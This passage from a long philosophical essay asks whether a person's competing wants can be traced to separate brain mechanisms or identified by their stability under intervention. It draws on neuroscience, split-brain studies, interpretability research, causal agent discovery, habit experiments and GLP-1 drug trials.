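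McClure, Laibson and colleagues proposed in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004) that the two parameters reflect two brain systems. The limbic system, which they associated with impulse, would produce the special weight on the present, and the lateral prefrontal cortex and connected areas would weigh rewards at any delay. They scanned 14 people who chose between a smaller sum and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from none to six weeks. Afterwards they picked one of each volunteer's choices at random and paid the selected reward at the promised time.

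Five limbic regions, including the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, were more active when one of the options was money that day. Other prefrontal areas and parietal areas were active in all the choices, and more so in difficult ones. When people could have money that day but chose to wait, these areas were more active than the limbic ones. When people took the early money, the two groups were about equally active, with a slight tendency toward more limbic activity.

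This result has a simpler explanation than a patient self and an impatient self in the same brain. Most people value money more if they can have it today, so any region whose activity reflects how much the options are worth would be more active when one of them is immediate, whether or not the region belongs to an impatient self.

Kable and Glimcher (2007) found a way to separate the two explanations in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, using a measure of how steeply each person discounts. Glimcher, Kable and Louie, in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, describe how they estimated this for ten people from 576 to 720 choices. The curves were hyperbolic, which means that a sum A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD), where k is larger for less patient people. An offer of $40 in thirty days is worth about $31 now to someone with a k of 0.01 and $10 to someone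 with a k of 0.1. If the limbic areas serve an impatient self, they should respond weakly to that offer in both people, because the money is a month away. If they reflect overall value, they should respond much more strongly in the patient person.

Kable and Glimcher found the second pattern. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed the value that each person's own choices implied. These are three of the regions that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system. Consistent with this result, *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* later reported that activity in the striatum, extending into the medial prefrontal cortex, reflected differences in discounted value.

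The single-signal view is stronger here, but it allows for separate processes that influence the signal. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation of a region outside the valuation areas, and its results suggest that this region helps people wait by keeping their attention on their own future. On this account, the region would be a strange candidate for a patient subagent, because it supplies no preferences of its own and only makes future outcomes more vivid to a valuation system that serves the whole person. The woman's noon resolution and her late-night cake may both come from one valuation system that receives different inputs at different hours.

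### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has better evidence for a division that most people would not have drawn. He separates *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. Researchers can measure liking in rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. They measure wanting by how readily the rats approach and eat.

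Berridge and Robinson (1998) used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and neostriatum. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as other rats did. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than normal between their nerve cells. The mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer pauses, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they ate it. Opioid drugs injected into one small spot in the nucleus accumbens increase both lip-licking and eating, so they don't separate the two responses as cleanly as changes in dopamine do.

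These experiments are more persuasive than the scans because the researchers changed one process and watched what happened to the other. If human brains are similar, the division also matters for deciding whose wants count. The woman might feel a strong pull towards the cake but get little pleasure from eating it, so a friend who took the pull as proof that she would enjoy it could be wrong.

The distinction between wanting and liking does not separate a dieter from a craver, because dopamine can make a person want fruit as well as cake, so both subagents would use the same wanting system. Liking is also a weak candidate for a subagent. It is a reaction to food already in the mouth, and someone with only that reaction would starve beside food, like Berridge's rats.

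### People with divided brains

Surgeons have produced a more drastic separation in some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In the University of Amsterdam's news release *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the psychologist Yair Pinto says that studying these patients is the only way to learn what happens when large subsystems of the brain stop communicating, since nobody can isolate such subsystems in a healthy person. If near-decomposability identifies subagents in anyone, it should do so in these patients.

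The classic split-brain results suggest two agents. Each half of the brain processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and speech usually depends on the left half. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier case in which a patient was shown the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reported seeing only "dog" but drew a fire with the left hand, and neither half combined the words into "hotdog".

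*Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged this picture with extensive tests of two patients. Neither could compare an object on the left with one on the right, so their perception seemed divided. But both could use either hand or speech to report that something had appeared anywhere in view, where it was, and often what it was. The type of response made no difference, even on trials where the patients were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. *Visual integration across fixation*, a follow-up by Pinto's group, found that a patient did not automatically combine what was on the two sides but could do so deliberately.

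Researchers from both camps then reviewed the evidence together in *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that some unity remains after the surgery and give three possible reasons, which could all be true. Information might cross through deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact. Each half of the brain has some control over the arm on its own side. And the halves might cue each other through behaviour, for instance when one half makes a tiny eye movement that indicates to the other where an object appeared. They consider the evidence too limited to say whether a patient has one conscious mind or two. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that the mind's unity is only apparent.

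Bekir and colleagues tested four new patients, and their findings supported the classic results. Three patients had no corpus callosum left, and the surgeon had spared about a centimetre at the back of the fourth patient's, BT's. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other.

| Patient | Corpus callosum left | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
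|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

TJ located every touch when she answered with the hand that was touched, but when asked to name an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responding that Pinto and colleagues had reported. They suggest that cueing explains the earlier results, but some of their tests had only a few trials, and NR managed several tasks that the surgery should have made hard.

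BT is more important for the theory of parts. Anatomists believed that the fibres at the back of the corpus callosum carry mainly vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to fail the tests of touch and language, but he passed them all. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports scans of patients from the same cohort. Activity remained coordinated across the two halves of the brain with only that centimetre intact. We therefore cannot tell from the number of fibres whether two parts are weakly coupled in Simon's sense. Bekir and colleagues suspect that integration collapses below some threshold of fibres. They also suspect that BT's brain reorganised itself, since he was tested about six years after surgery, and some patients with similar remnants did show selective problems when tested within months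 of surgery. If BT's brain did reorganise, a brain can gain or lose parts over time with no further change to its main connections.

These tests measured what one half of the brain could do with information given to the other, not whether the two halves want different things. De Haan and colleagues note that, apart from odd incidents soon after surgery, patients behave normally around other people and say they feel unchanged. Suppose that cutting the remaining centimetre of BT's corpus callosum did create two agents, each with the same affection for his family and taste in food as before. A rule that gave every subagent equal weight would then count each of his wants twice, and it seems odd for surgery to affect his welfare in that way.

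### Testing the methods on a known machine

It is hard to tell whether brain research has found the right parts because nobody has the brain's plans to check against. To avoid this problem, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers whose plans they had. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as the chip's behaviours.

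"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports what happened to three video games when single transistors in a simulated chip were disabled. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needed and another did not. A researcher who did not know this might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

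Recording the chip's activity was little more informative. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that none of the transistors they examined had a direct role in setting it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip, as brain scans do, produced rhythms much like those of a brain. A standard method for inferring which regions influence which found some real links, such as the effect of the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, but missed others. Breaking down the activity of all the transistors at once into six patterns correctly identified the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing, but revealed little about how the chip computes.

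Electrical engineers know the chip's parts, so the failure lies in the methods. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too quickly from a chip to a brain, and they think that tasks isolating one kind of computation would have made the effects of damage easier to interpret. Their results give more reason to doubt the scans of impatience, which compare average activity in a few regions, than Berridge's work, which changed a specific chemical and measured two specific reactions. Even a perfect map of the chip would show no part devoted to Donkey Kong, because the game's rules are in the program that the chip reads from memory. Similarly, a person's goals might depend on what the brain has learned, using machinery that serves many other goals too.

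### Several accounts of one network

Better methods might still not produce a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations fit the internal workings of an artificial neural network small enough for them to check the possibilities. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

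Méloux and colleagues searched the network in two ways. First, they looked for *circuits*, pieces of the network that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed everything else, and listed the logical steps each neuron in a circuit could be carrying out. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. Second, they took two candidate sets of steps and looked for matching places in the network. They used a stricter test, altering a step and checking that the output changed as predicted, and still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each candidate.

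The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives defenders of the criterion some hope, since a brain does many things at once. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

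These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because some of the circuits overlap heavily. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for every component, including those it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would help much, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only needs to predict or control the network can use any explanation that works. But the choice of explanation matters to a husband deciding whether to lock the larder if one account of his wife's brain contains a part that wants cake most and another does not.

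### Which component holds the preferences?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Learning human preferences* that even if everyone agreed on the mechanism, many ways of labelling its components would fit it. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is its policy, what it does in every situation. Many algorithms can produce the same policy, and *white-box* knowledge is the algorithm the agent uses, including which components feed into which. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels for the components, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

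We can require a layout in which observations feed into beliefs and preferences, and both of these feed into an action selector. That excludes the silliest labels, but we can still swap "beliefs" and "preferences", because they occupy similar places in the layout. We can also move the boundaries. If we call almost the entire algorithm the action selector, beliefs and preferences do nothing but pass information along. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because we don't have to specify where the real boundaries are. It resembles the first absurd pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which the planner does everything and the reward function is empty. Armstrong thinks that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from the policy, but a bad one for deciding how to label the algorithm's parts.

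His solution is to say more about what preferences are. For example, preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so a component that shifts with every observation is unlikely to be a preference. Each such assumption rules out some labellings, but someone has to supply it because it can't be learned by watching the algorithm run.

Commenters on the post disputed this in two ways. One asked why preferences should be a component, since they might be something an observer calculates from many components, as one can calculate an average that a machine never computes. The reply was that such a calculation is just another model, in the observer's head. That seems to concede the commenter's point on the separate-mechanism criterion, because if preferences exist only in the observer's model, nobody will find them by looking for parts.

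Another commenter thought Armstrong was too pessimistic about simplicity. Dividing a program into reusable modules usually makes it shorter, and a component for preferences is very reusable. For example, when hockey teams change ends for the second period, someone who describes each team as wanting to score in the opponents' goal only has to update one fact, while someone who has only listed the players' movements must start again. Armstrong answered that people find this division easy because they already have a theory of how minds work, and that a system without one might not. This would have to be tested by experiment.

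The hockey example shows that looking for reusable components can locate a boundary, but this doesn't determine what each side wants. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, we could describe each team as wanting the puck in its own goal and always playing to prevent that. To reject that description, we have to assume that players generally try to get what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but we can't see it in the layout.

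### Parts without wants, and wants without parts

Taken literally, the criterion also includes too much. The early stages of vision, which detect edges and motion, are among the brain's clearest examples of modules and fit Fodor's idea of encapsulation well. But nobody thinks that the woman's edge detectors want anything, or that a doctor choosing her treatment should consult them. The same is true of the circuits that keep her balance. A defender can reply that subagents have preferences by definition, so the criterion should apply only to modules that have preferences. That is a sensible reply, but it requires a way to tell which modules have them, and Armstrong argues that the mechanism alone does not provide one.

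The opposite error, overlooking a subagent because it has no module of its own, is more serious for anyone deciding whose wants count. Suppose the woman cares about keeping her promises. This takes memory, language, an idea of what other people expect and a dislike of letting them down, all of which also serve other purposes. There may be no group of neurons that is strongly coupled within itself, weakly coupled to the rest and devoted to promises. If only modules can be subagents, no part of her wants to keep her word, although a hunger circuit in her hypothalamus may well qualify as a part that wants food. Someone who is only predicting her behaviour could accept that and treat promise-keeping as the product of several modules. But her husband has promised her that he will keep the larder locked, and he would be wrong to consider her hunger and ignore her respect for promises just because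 only the hunger has its own circuit in the brain.

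## Stability under intervention

Suppose the woman who eats late at night has promised her sister to give up cake until Easter. Her sister then releases her from the promise, and she starts eating cake again, though her hunger, sleep and taste in food have not changed. So something in her was keeping the promise, even if the neurons involved also have many other functions.

The stability criterion counts something as a subagent if it keeps pursuing the same goal when circumstances change, and if someone could alter it while the rest of the person stayed the same. Neither condition requires a subagent to have its own place in the brain. Two subagents could share most of their neurons and meet both conditions, much as two programs can run on one computer and still be closed separately. A compact circuit that produced the same movement regardless of the result would not count as a subagent,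 because it would not be pursuing anything.

### Changing one thing at a time

The philosopher Jim Woodward gives both conditions a general form. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), he holds that the parts of a mechanism follow generalisations that are *invariant under interventions*, meaning they still hold when somebody changes the things they relate. He also requires that one could, in principle, change how one part behaves independently of the others.

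A causal relationship is usually invariant only across some background conditions. The post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes an imaginary racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, so that dark skin leads to illiteracy. In a society that schools everyone, the link would disappear. A taste for cake that appears only when the woman's mother visits would be similarly limited to particular conditions, and so would be a weaker candidate for a subagent than a taste that survives changes of company and mood.

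*Intervention* also has a strict meaning here, for which the encyclopedia entry *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions. To find out whether craving makes the woman eat, we would have to set her craving ourselves, so that nothing else determined it. Whatever we used to set it must not affect her eating except through the craving. It must not share a cause with her eating, as it would if we gave her a pill only on evenings when she was already full. And it must leave the other causes of her eating unchanged.

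An example from the entry, with numbers and labels added, shows why such a change can settle what observation cannot. Let X be the woman's stress, Y her craving and Z the grams of cake she eats, with U and V standing for all other influences:

Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. The new equation fits every record of her stress, craving and cake exactly as well as the one it replaces. But if we lower her craving by one unit and hold her stress steady, the original equation predicts that she will eat three grams less cake, while the new one, read as a causal claim, predicts no change.

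An intervention could separate the dieter and craver from the abstainer and snacker in the same way. Suppose a drug weakens one subagent, the other takes up the weight it loses, and both go on wanting what they wanted before. Logarithmic pooling then gives these probabilities:

| What the drug does | Fruit | Cake | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Halves the craver's weight | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
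| Removes the craver | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Halves the snacker's weight | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Removes the snacker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

We have evidence for the craver if she turns from cake to fruit, and for the snacker if she mostly stops eating at night. These predictions depend on invariance. If the drug could also change what a subagent wants, either pair would fit any result, because we could always redescribe the altered subagent to match the result.

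Removing a subagent would also show how extreme the two parts are, which comparing calm and stressful evenings could not. With the craver gone, the dieter would act alone, and we could read its preferences directly from the person's choices. In practice, it would be hard to know whether the craver had gone completely.

### Finding agents in a causal graph

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a plumber who blocks a pipe is an agent and a rock that happens to block it is not, because only the plumber would fetch something else if the pipe were wider. The paper focuses mainly on AI systems, but the definition also covers people and animals, and the paper gives a procedure for applying it.

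Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time, so the mouse goes right. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and the mouse goes left if it finds out about the change.

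An ordinary causal graph of this scene has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of these three variables, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. For the choice it is the mouse's decision rule, for the position it is how slippery the ice is, and for getting the cheese it is where the cheese tends to be.

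The first step is to find the arrows. An experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and checks whether the other changes. The decision rule changes with the location of the cheese. It also changes with the ice, because a mouse that usually slips should set off in the wrong direction on purpose. Arrows therefore run from both variables to the decision rule.

Interventions can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. An arrow is *terminal* if it survives this kind of cut but disappears when the mouse's choice has no effects at all. The arrow from the cheese meets both conditions.

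Terminal arrows, which run from goals to decisions, then identify the agents, because any goals and decisions they connect belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under several assumptions, including that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation. A dieter who would eat cake one evening in ten does not satisfy that assumption, so the method applies only roughly to subagents.

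A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on when the room got cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. People pass easily, partly because we can tell them what has changed.

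Another of the paper's examples is a learning system in which a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic adapts when the rewards change, but the actor adapts only when the critic's predictions change, so the method finds two agents with different goals. A graph that omits the variables linking them contains a single reward-seeking agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider this graph accurate too, though less detailed. A person might likewise be one agent at one level of detail and two at another.

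In the other example, a human and a robot share a goal, and the procedure merges them. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it. For subagents, merging may be an advantage. If cutting the last fibres between the halves of a patient's brain left two agents with identical wants, a method that merged them would count each want only once.

### One agent at night, or two agents across the day

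When applied to the woman's choice at eleven o'clock, the method yields one agent with two goals rather than a dieter and a craver. Suppose she eats cake more often when we bake one that adds no weight and tell her so, and less often when we bake one that tastes of nothing. Her choice then responds to both weight and taste, and if each matters to her for its own sake, two terminal arrows lead to a single decision.

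The procedure can find two agents in one person if her decisions serve different goals. Suppose she decides at noon whether to buy a cake based only on her weight, and decides at night how much to eat based only on taste. No terminal arrow connects the two decisions, so the noon shopper and the night eater count as separate agents. The shopper might start buying cake again if it became tasteless, which would make her seem to care about taste. To test this, the procedure holds her night-time rule fixed. If the shopper stops responding to taste when she knows she will eat the same amount at night regardless, taste mattered to her only because it affected how much the eater ate.

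The result is fragile, though. If she also eats slightly less at night when the cake is more fattening, because she cares about her weight, the two decisions share a goal and the method again finds one agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, changes the method to allow for degrees of goal-directedness. It objects that the earlier paper never says what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model of the mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the earlier procedure finds an agent only when they are included. The newer method measures how much better we can predict a choice by assuming that it serves a certain goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores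 zero.

A graded score suits a weak subagent better than a yes or no. But a mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as predictable as that of a mouse that runs towards it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues would need a further step to tell the two apart. Their measure also covers only behaviour in circumstances that actually arise. They concede that it can therefore fail to distinguish a real goal from something that usually accompanies it, and suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might help.

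*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives a clear example of parts that can be changed independently. Its simulated agents have stable preferences for kinds of places and separate beliefs about which places are closed. Each agent picks a kind of place it likes, chooses one it thinks is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there. One can change either the preferences or the beliefs alone and work out where the agent will go. But the researchers built this separation into the simulation and trained their model on the true answers, which nobody can do with a person.

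### Habits that outlive their reward

Psychologists have run a simpler version of the test since the early 1980s. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the original procedure, *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. The rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them a drug that causes nausea after they eat. The rats then return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so that they cannot learn during the test that the pellets have lost their appeal.

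After moderate training, the rats press less for food they no longer want, but after long training they keep pressing. Researchers call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit.

A habit of this kind is not a subagent under the stability criterion because, as with the thermostat that goes on heating, the behavior does not depend on what it achieves. The separate-mechanism criterion might give the opposite verdict, since studies of brain damage in rats support distinct systems for habits and for goal-directed action. But the habit system could be a distinct part of the brain without having goals.

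De Wit and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. If the woman would eat stale cake at eleven in her own kitchen but refuse it anywhere else, her cake-eating is largely a habit, and a friend who hid the cake would not be frustrating a part of her that craves it. If she refuses stale cake even in her kitchen, something in her wants what fresh cake gives her.

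Habits have proved hard to produce in people. Only one experiment, with 31 participants, had shown that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation before de Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect. All five of their attempts failed.

In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected side. In another experiment, 51 people pressed keys to earn M&Ms or popcorn, some for one day and some for three. The three-day group averaged about 11,400 presses and the one-day group about 2,100. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups cut back on pressing for it by similar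 amounts.

These results may mean only that the training was too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported that longer training with a game on a mobile app did make people less sensitive to devaluation, although the more engaged players tended to remain goal-directed despite practicing more.

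Even when a person clearly keeps pressing after devaluation, the test can't distinguish a stronger habit from weaker control over it. In earlier work, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had extended training more often kept trying to avoid a shock after it was disconnected than others did. De Wit and colleagues think weaker goal-directed control explains this better than stronger habits. If so, the test has found a weakened subagent rather than an added habit, but only further interventions could tell which it was.

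### Drugs that lower craving

Drugs can act on a want more directly than stale popcorn does. GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite, are used to treat diabetes and obesity, and some people taking them reported losing interest in alcohol too. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer et al., 2025) tested this effect in 48 adults with the disorder. Half received weekly low-dose injections of semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, for nine weeks, and half received a placebo.

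Semaglutide reduced weekly craving (a standardised effect of −0.39) and the number of drinks on days when people drank (−0.41). The researchers count 0.3 as a medium effect and 0.5 as a large one. In a laboratory session where people could drink as they liked, semaglutide reduced the amount of alcohol consumed among the 25 with complete data (−0.48). But the researchers found no evidence that it changed the number of days on which people drank.

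This could be a sign of two processes, one controlling whether a person drinks on a given day and the other how much, with the drug altering only the second. But a trial of 48 people could easily have missed a modest change in drinking days. Hendershot and colleagues also excluded anyone who was trying to cut down, so the trial could not show whether a resolve to drink less stays the same when craving weakens, which is what we would want to know about a dieter and a craver.

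The effect extended beyond alcohol. Participants taking semaglutide lost about 5% of their body weight, and among the 13 participants who smoked, those taking the drug cut down on cigarettes more than the others did. If the same drug weakens the desire for food, alcohol and cigarettes together, its effect gives no reason to think that a separate subagent craves each one.

Other evidence is mixed. In a trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, 127 patients enrolled and 58 finished, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. The drug did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days, but *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* notes that it weakened the brain's response to alcohol cues such as pictures. A far larger study, *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder*, examined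 the records of 83,825 patients with obesity. Those on semaglutide had a 50% to 56% lower risk of developing alcohol use disorder or relapsing within a year than those on other weight-loss drugs. But the study did not assign the drugs at random, so whatever led a patient to semaglutide might also have affected their drinking, which breaks one of the four conditions on an intervention.

The most suggestive result for the woman in the kitchen comes from the six-week trial *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*. People taking tirzepatide, which acts on the GLP-1 receptor and one other, ate 72% fewer calories at lunch by the end than at the start. Appetite fell on many measures, but *cognitive restraint*, the deliberate effort to limit one's eating, did not change. People also cut back about equally on fat, carbohydrate and protein. This looks more like weakening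 a snacker than a craver, while leaving the opposing part unchanged.

Semaglutide's effect on eating is still weak evidence for dividing a person into an abstainer and a snacker. Eating less of everything at lunch doesn't show how someone chooses between fruit and cake, and *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists at the Crossroads of Circadian Biology* reports that semaglutide helps people control cravings for several kinds of food. It also finds little direct evidence about late-night eating.

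People sometimes describe the want itself as *food noise*, or persistent, intrusive thoughts about food. According to *Food Noise in Obesity*, no biological pathway is specific to it, and the questionnaires that measure it overlap with measures of craving and of preoccupation with food. Food noise therefore does badly on the separate-mechanism criterion. It could do better on stability if a drug reduced these thoughts without affecting the person's other thoughts. But because the questionnaires overlap, a drop in both food noise and craving might be one change measured twice.

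It is also unclear how selectively these drugs act on craving. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether people drink less because alcohol appeals to them less, because they have lost weight or because the treatment makes them feel unwell. If nausea explains the effect, the drug reduces drinking without acting on craving, and we learn little from the trials about a craving subagent. Berridge's experiments on wanting and liking came closer to the ideal because they changed one chemical and measured two reactions.

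The rest of the person may also change. *Starvation ketosis following self-administered tirzepatide obtained via online services* describes a young woman who took tirzepatide without supervision and whose doctors later diagnosed anorexia. It warns that drugs of this type can improve or worsen the symptoms of eating disorders. Perhaps her wish to restrict food was as strong as before and met less opposition, which would fit the criterion. But if the drug also strengthened the wish, it changed more than one part.

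### Compulsions and ideals

A man might feel driven to wash his hands forty times a day and also want to be patient with his children. When the tap breaks, he uses bottled water, and when that runs out, he buys wipes. His patience disappears whenever he is tired. The urge to wash easily passes the test of stability, because its goal stays the same while the means change, but the wish to be patient seems to fail. Yet he might say that the wish to be patient is the best part of him and that the urge to wash is an illness.

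A defender can reply that the ideal is weak but not unstable. In terms of logarithmic pooling, tiredness may lower its weight without changing its preferences. *The Addict in Us all* gives a reason to expect this. Overriding a bad habit requires constantly watching for its triggers, and people have limited attention. A good intention can therefore fail because attention runs out, even though its aim hasn't changed. To check, we could give the man a quiet afternoon and see whether he is patient in the ways he hoped to be.

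This reply works for many ideals, but some change with their surroundings. The woman might want to be thin among her colleagues and stop caring at her sister's house, where nobody mentions weight. Her wish then has a narrow range of invariance and counts as less real under the criterion, although it might be the want she would most like a doctor to take seriously. Defenders can fairly say that the criterion is meant to describe how her behaviour arises, not to rank her wants, but they then concede that a stable want has no special claim on the doctor.

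### Interventions that create new parts

An intervention may also create the part that it seems to uncover. People who want to change their behaviour often make if-then plans, such as "if I come home from work, I will go jogging". *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* discusses the idea that making such a plan creates an automatic link between the situation and the action, without any practice. A therapist who asks the woman to plan what her dieting self will do at eleven o'clock may find a firm response the following week and mistake it for one that already existed before the plan.

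Such plans do not always work. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes earlier research in which the plans disrupted a response that people had practised for five days in a laboratory, but did not break unwanted smoking habits. De Wit and colleagues reminded their participants each day that they could stop pressing if they did not want the snack, and acknowledge that even this small intervention may have helped keep participants goal-directed.

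The best safeguard is to prevent learning during the test, as Adams and Dickinson did by disconnecting the lever from the food, and to compare the person with others who had no such instruction. When an intervention does create a part, as some drugs for Parkinson's disease can create an urge to gamble, the criterion can still show that the part exists now, but not whether it existed before the intervention.

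### Which interventions should count?

Preventing learning would conflict with the method of Kenton and colleagues, in which the mouse has to find out that the cheese has moved. Habits can change too, given enough time. If every cake in the house tasted of nothing for six months, the woman's habit of eating it would probably fade. The habit and the process that maintains it might therefore count as an agent over six months, like the thermostat and its designers, but not over one evening. A judgment about whether a part of her is an agent therefore has to specify a timescale.

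The predicted effect of switching off a subagent also depends on what switching it off means. If the abstainer disappears and the snacker makes the whole decision, the woman eats cake on about 25% of evenings instead of 30%. If the abstainer keeps half the weight but becomes indifferent between fruit, cake and nothing, she eats cake on about 33%. Someone who assumes the wrong meaning could therefore wrongly reject this pair of subagents.

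The choice of variables raises a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving a goal out of the graph can make a means to that goal look like the goal itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether anything is an agent always depends on such choices, including where we draw its boundary and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation might guide the choice.

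A husband deciding whether to lock the larder can reasonably test a decomposition only against the interventions available to him. He can lock the larder, buy fruit or bake something else, and he needs a decomposition that stays accurate when he does those things. A doctor who can prescribe semaglutide has other interventions available and may need different parts. Restricting the test in this way makes the criterion usable, but we can no longer expect stability alone to pick out one decomposition for everyone.

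Cartwright, in *Modularity*, challenges the more basic assumption that we can always alter one cause independently of the others, arguing that often we cannot. This might be true of the woman's parts if dieting makes her hungry and hunger feeds the craving, so that nothing weakens the dieter without also weakening the craver. Woodward requires only that a separate change be possible in principle, and *Causation and Manipulability* suggests that even a physically impossible intervention can meet this requirement, provided we can describe it coherently and work out its result. That protects the criterion from Cartwright's objection, but nobody can use an experiment that is impossible to perform to choose between decompositions.

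Interventions are most useful when they separate goals that usually go together. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, partly because a goal can always be stated more finely. They ask, for example, which part of a piece of cheese a mouse would go for if we separated out the proteins. An experiment could at least answer that question. Similarly, we could bake the woman a cake with a calorie-free sweetener. If she kept choosing it for months, then by this criterion the craver would want sweetness, even though a liking for sweet food helped her ancestors get enough energy.

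## Evolutionary function

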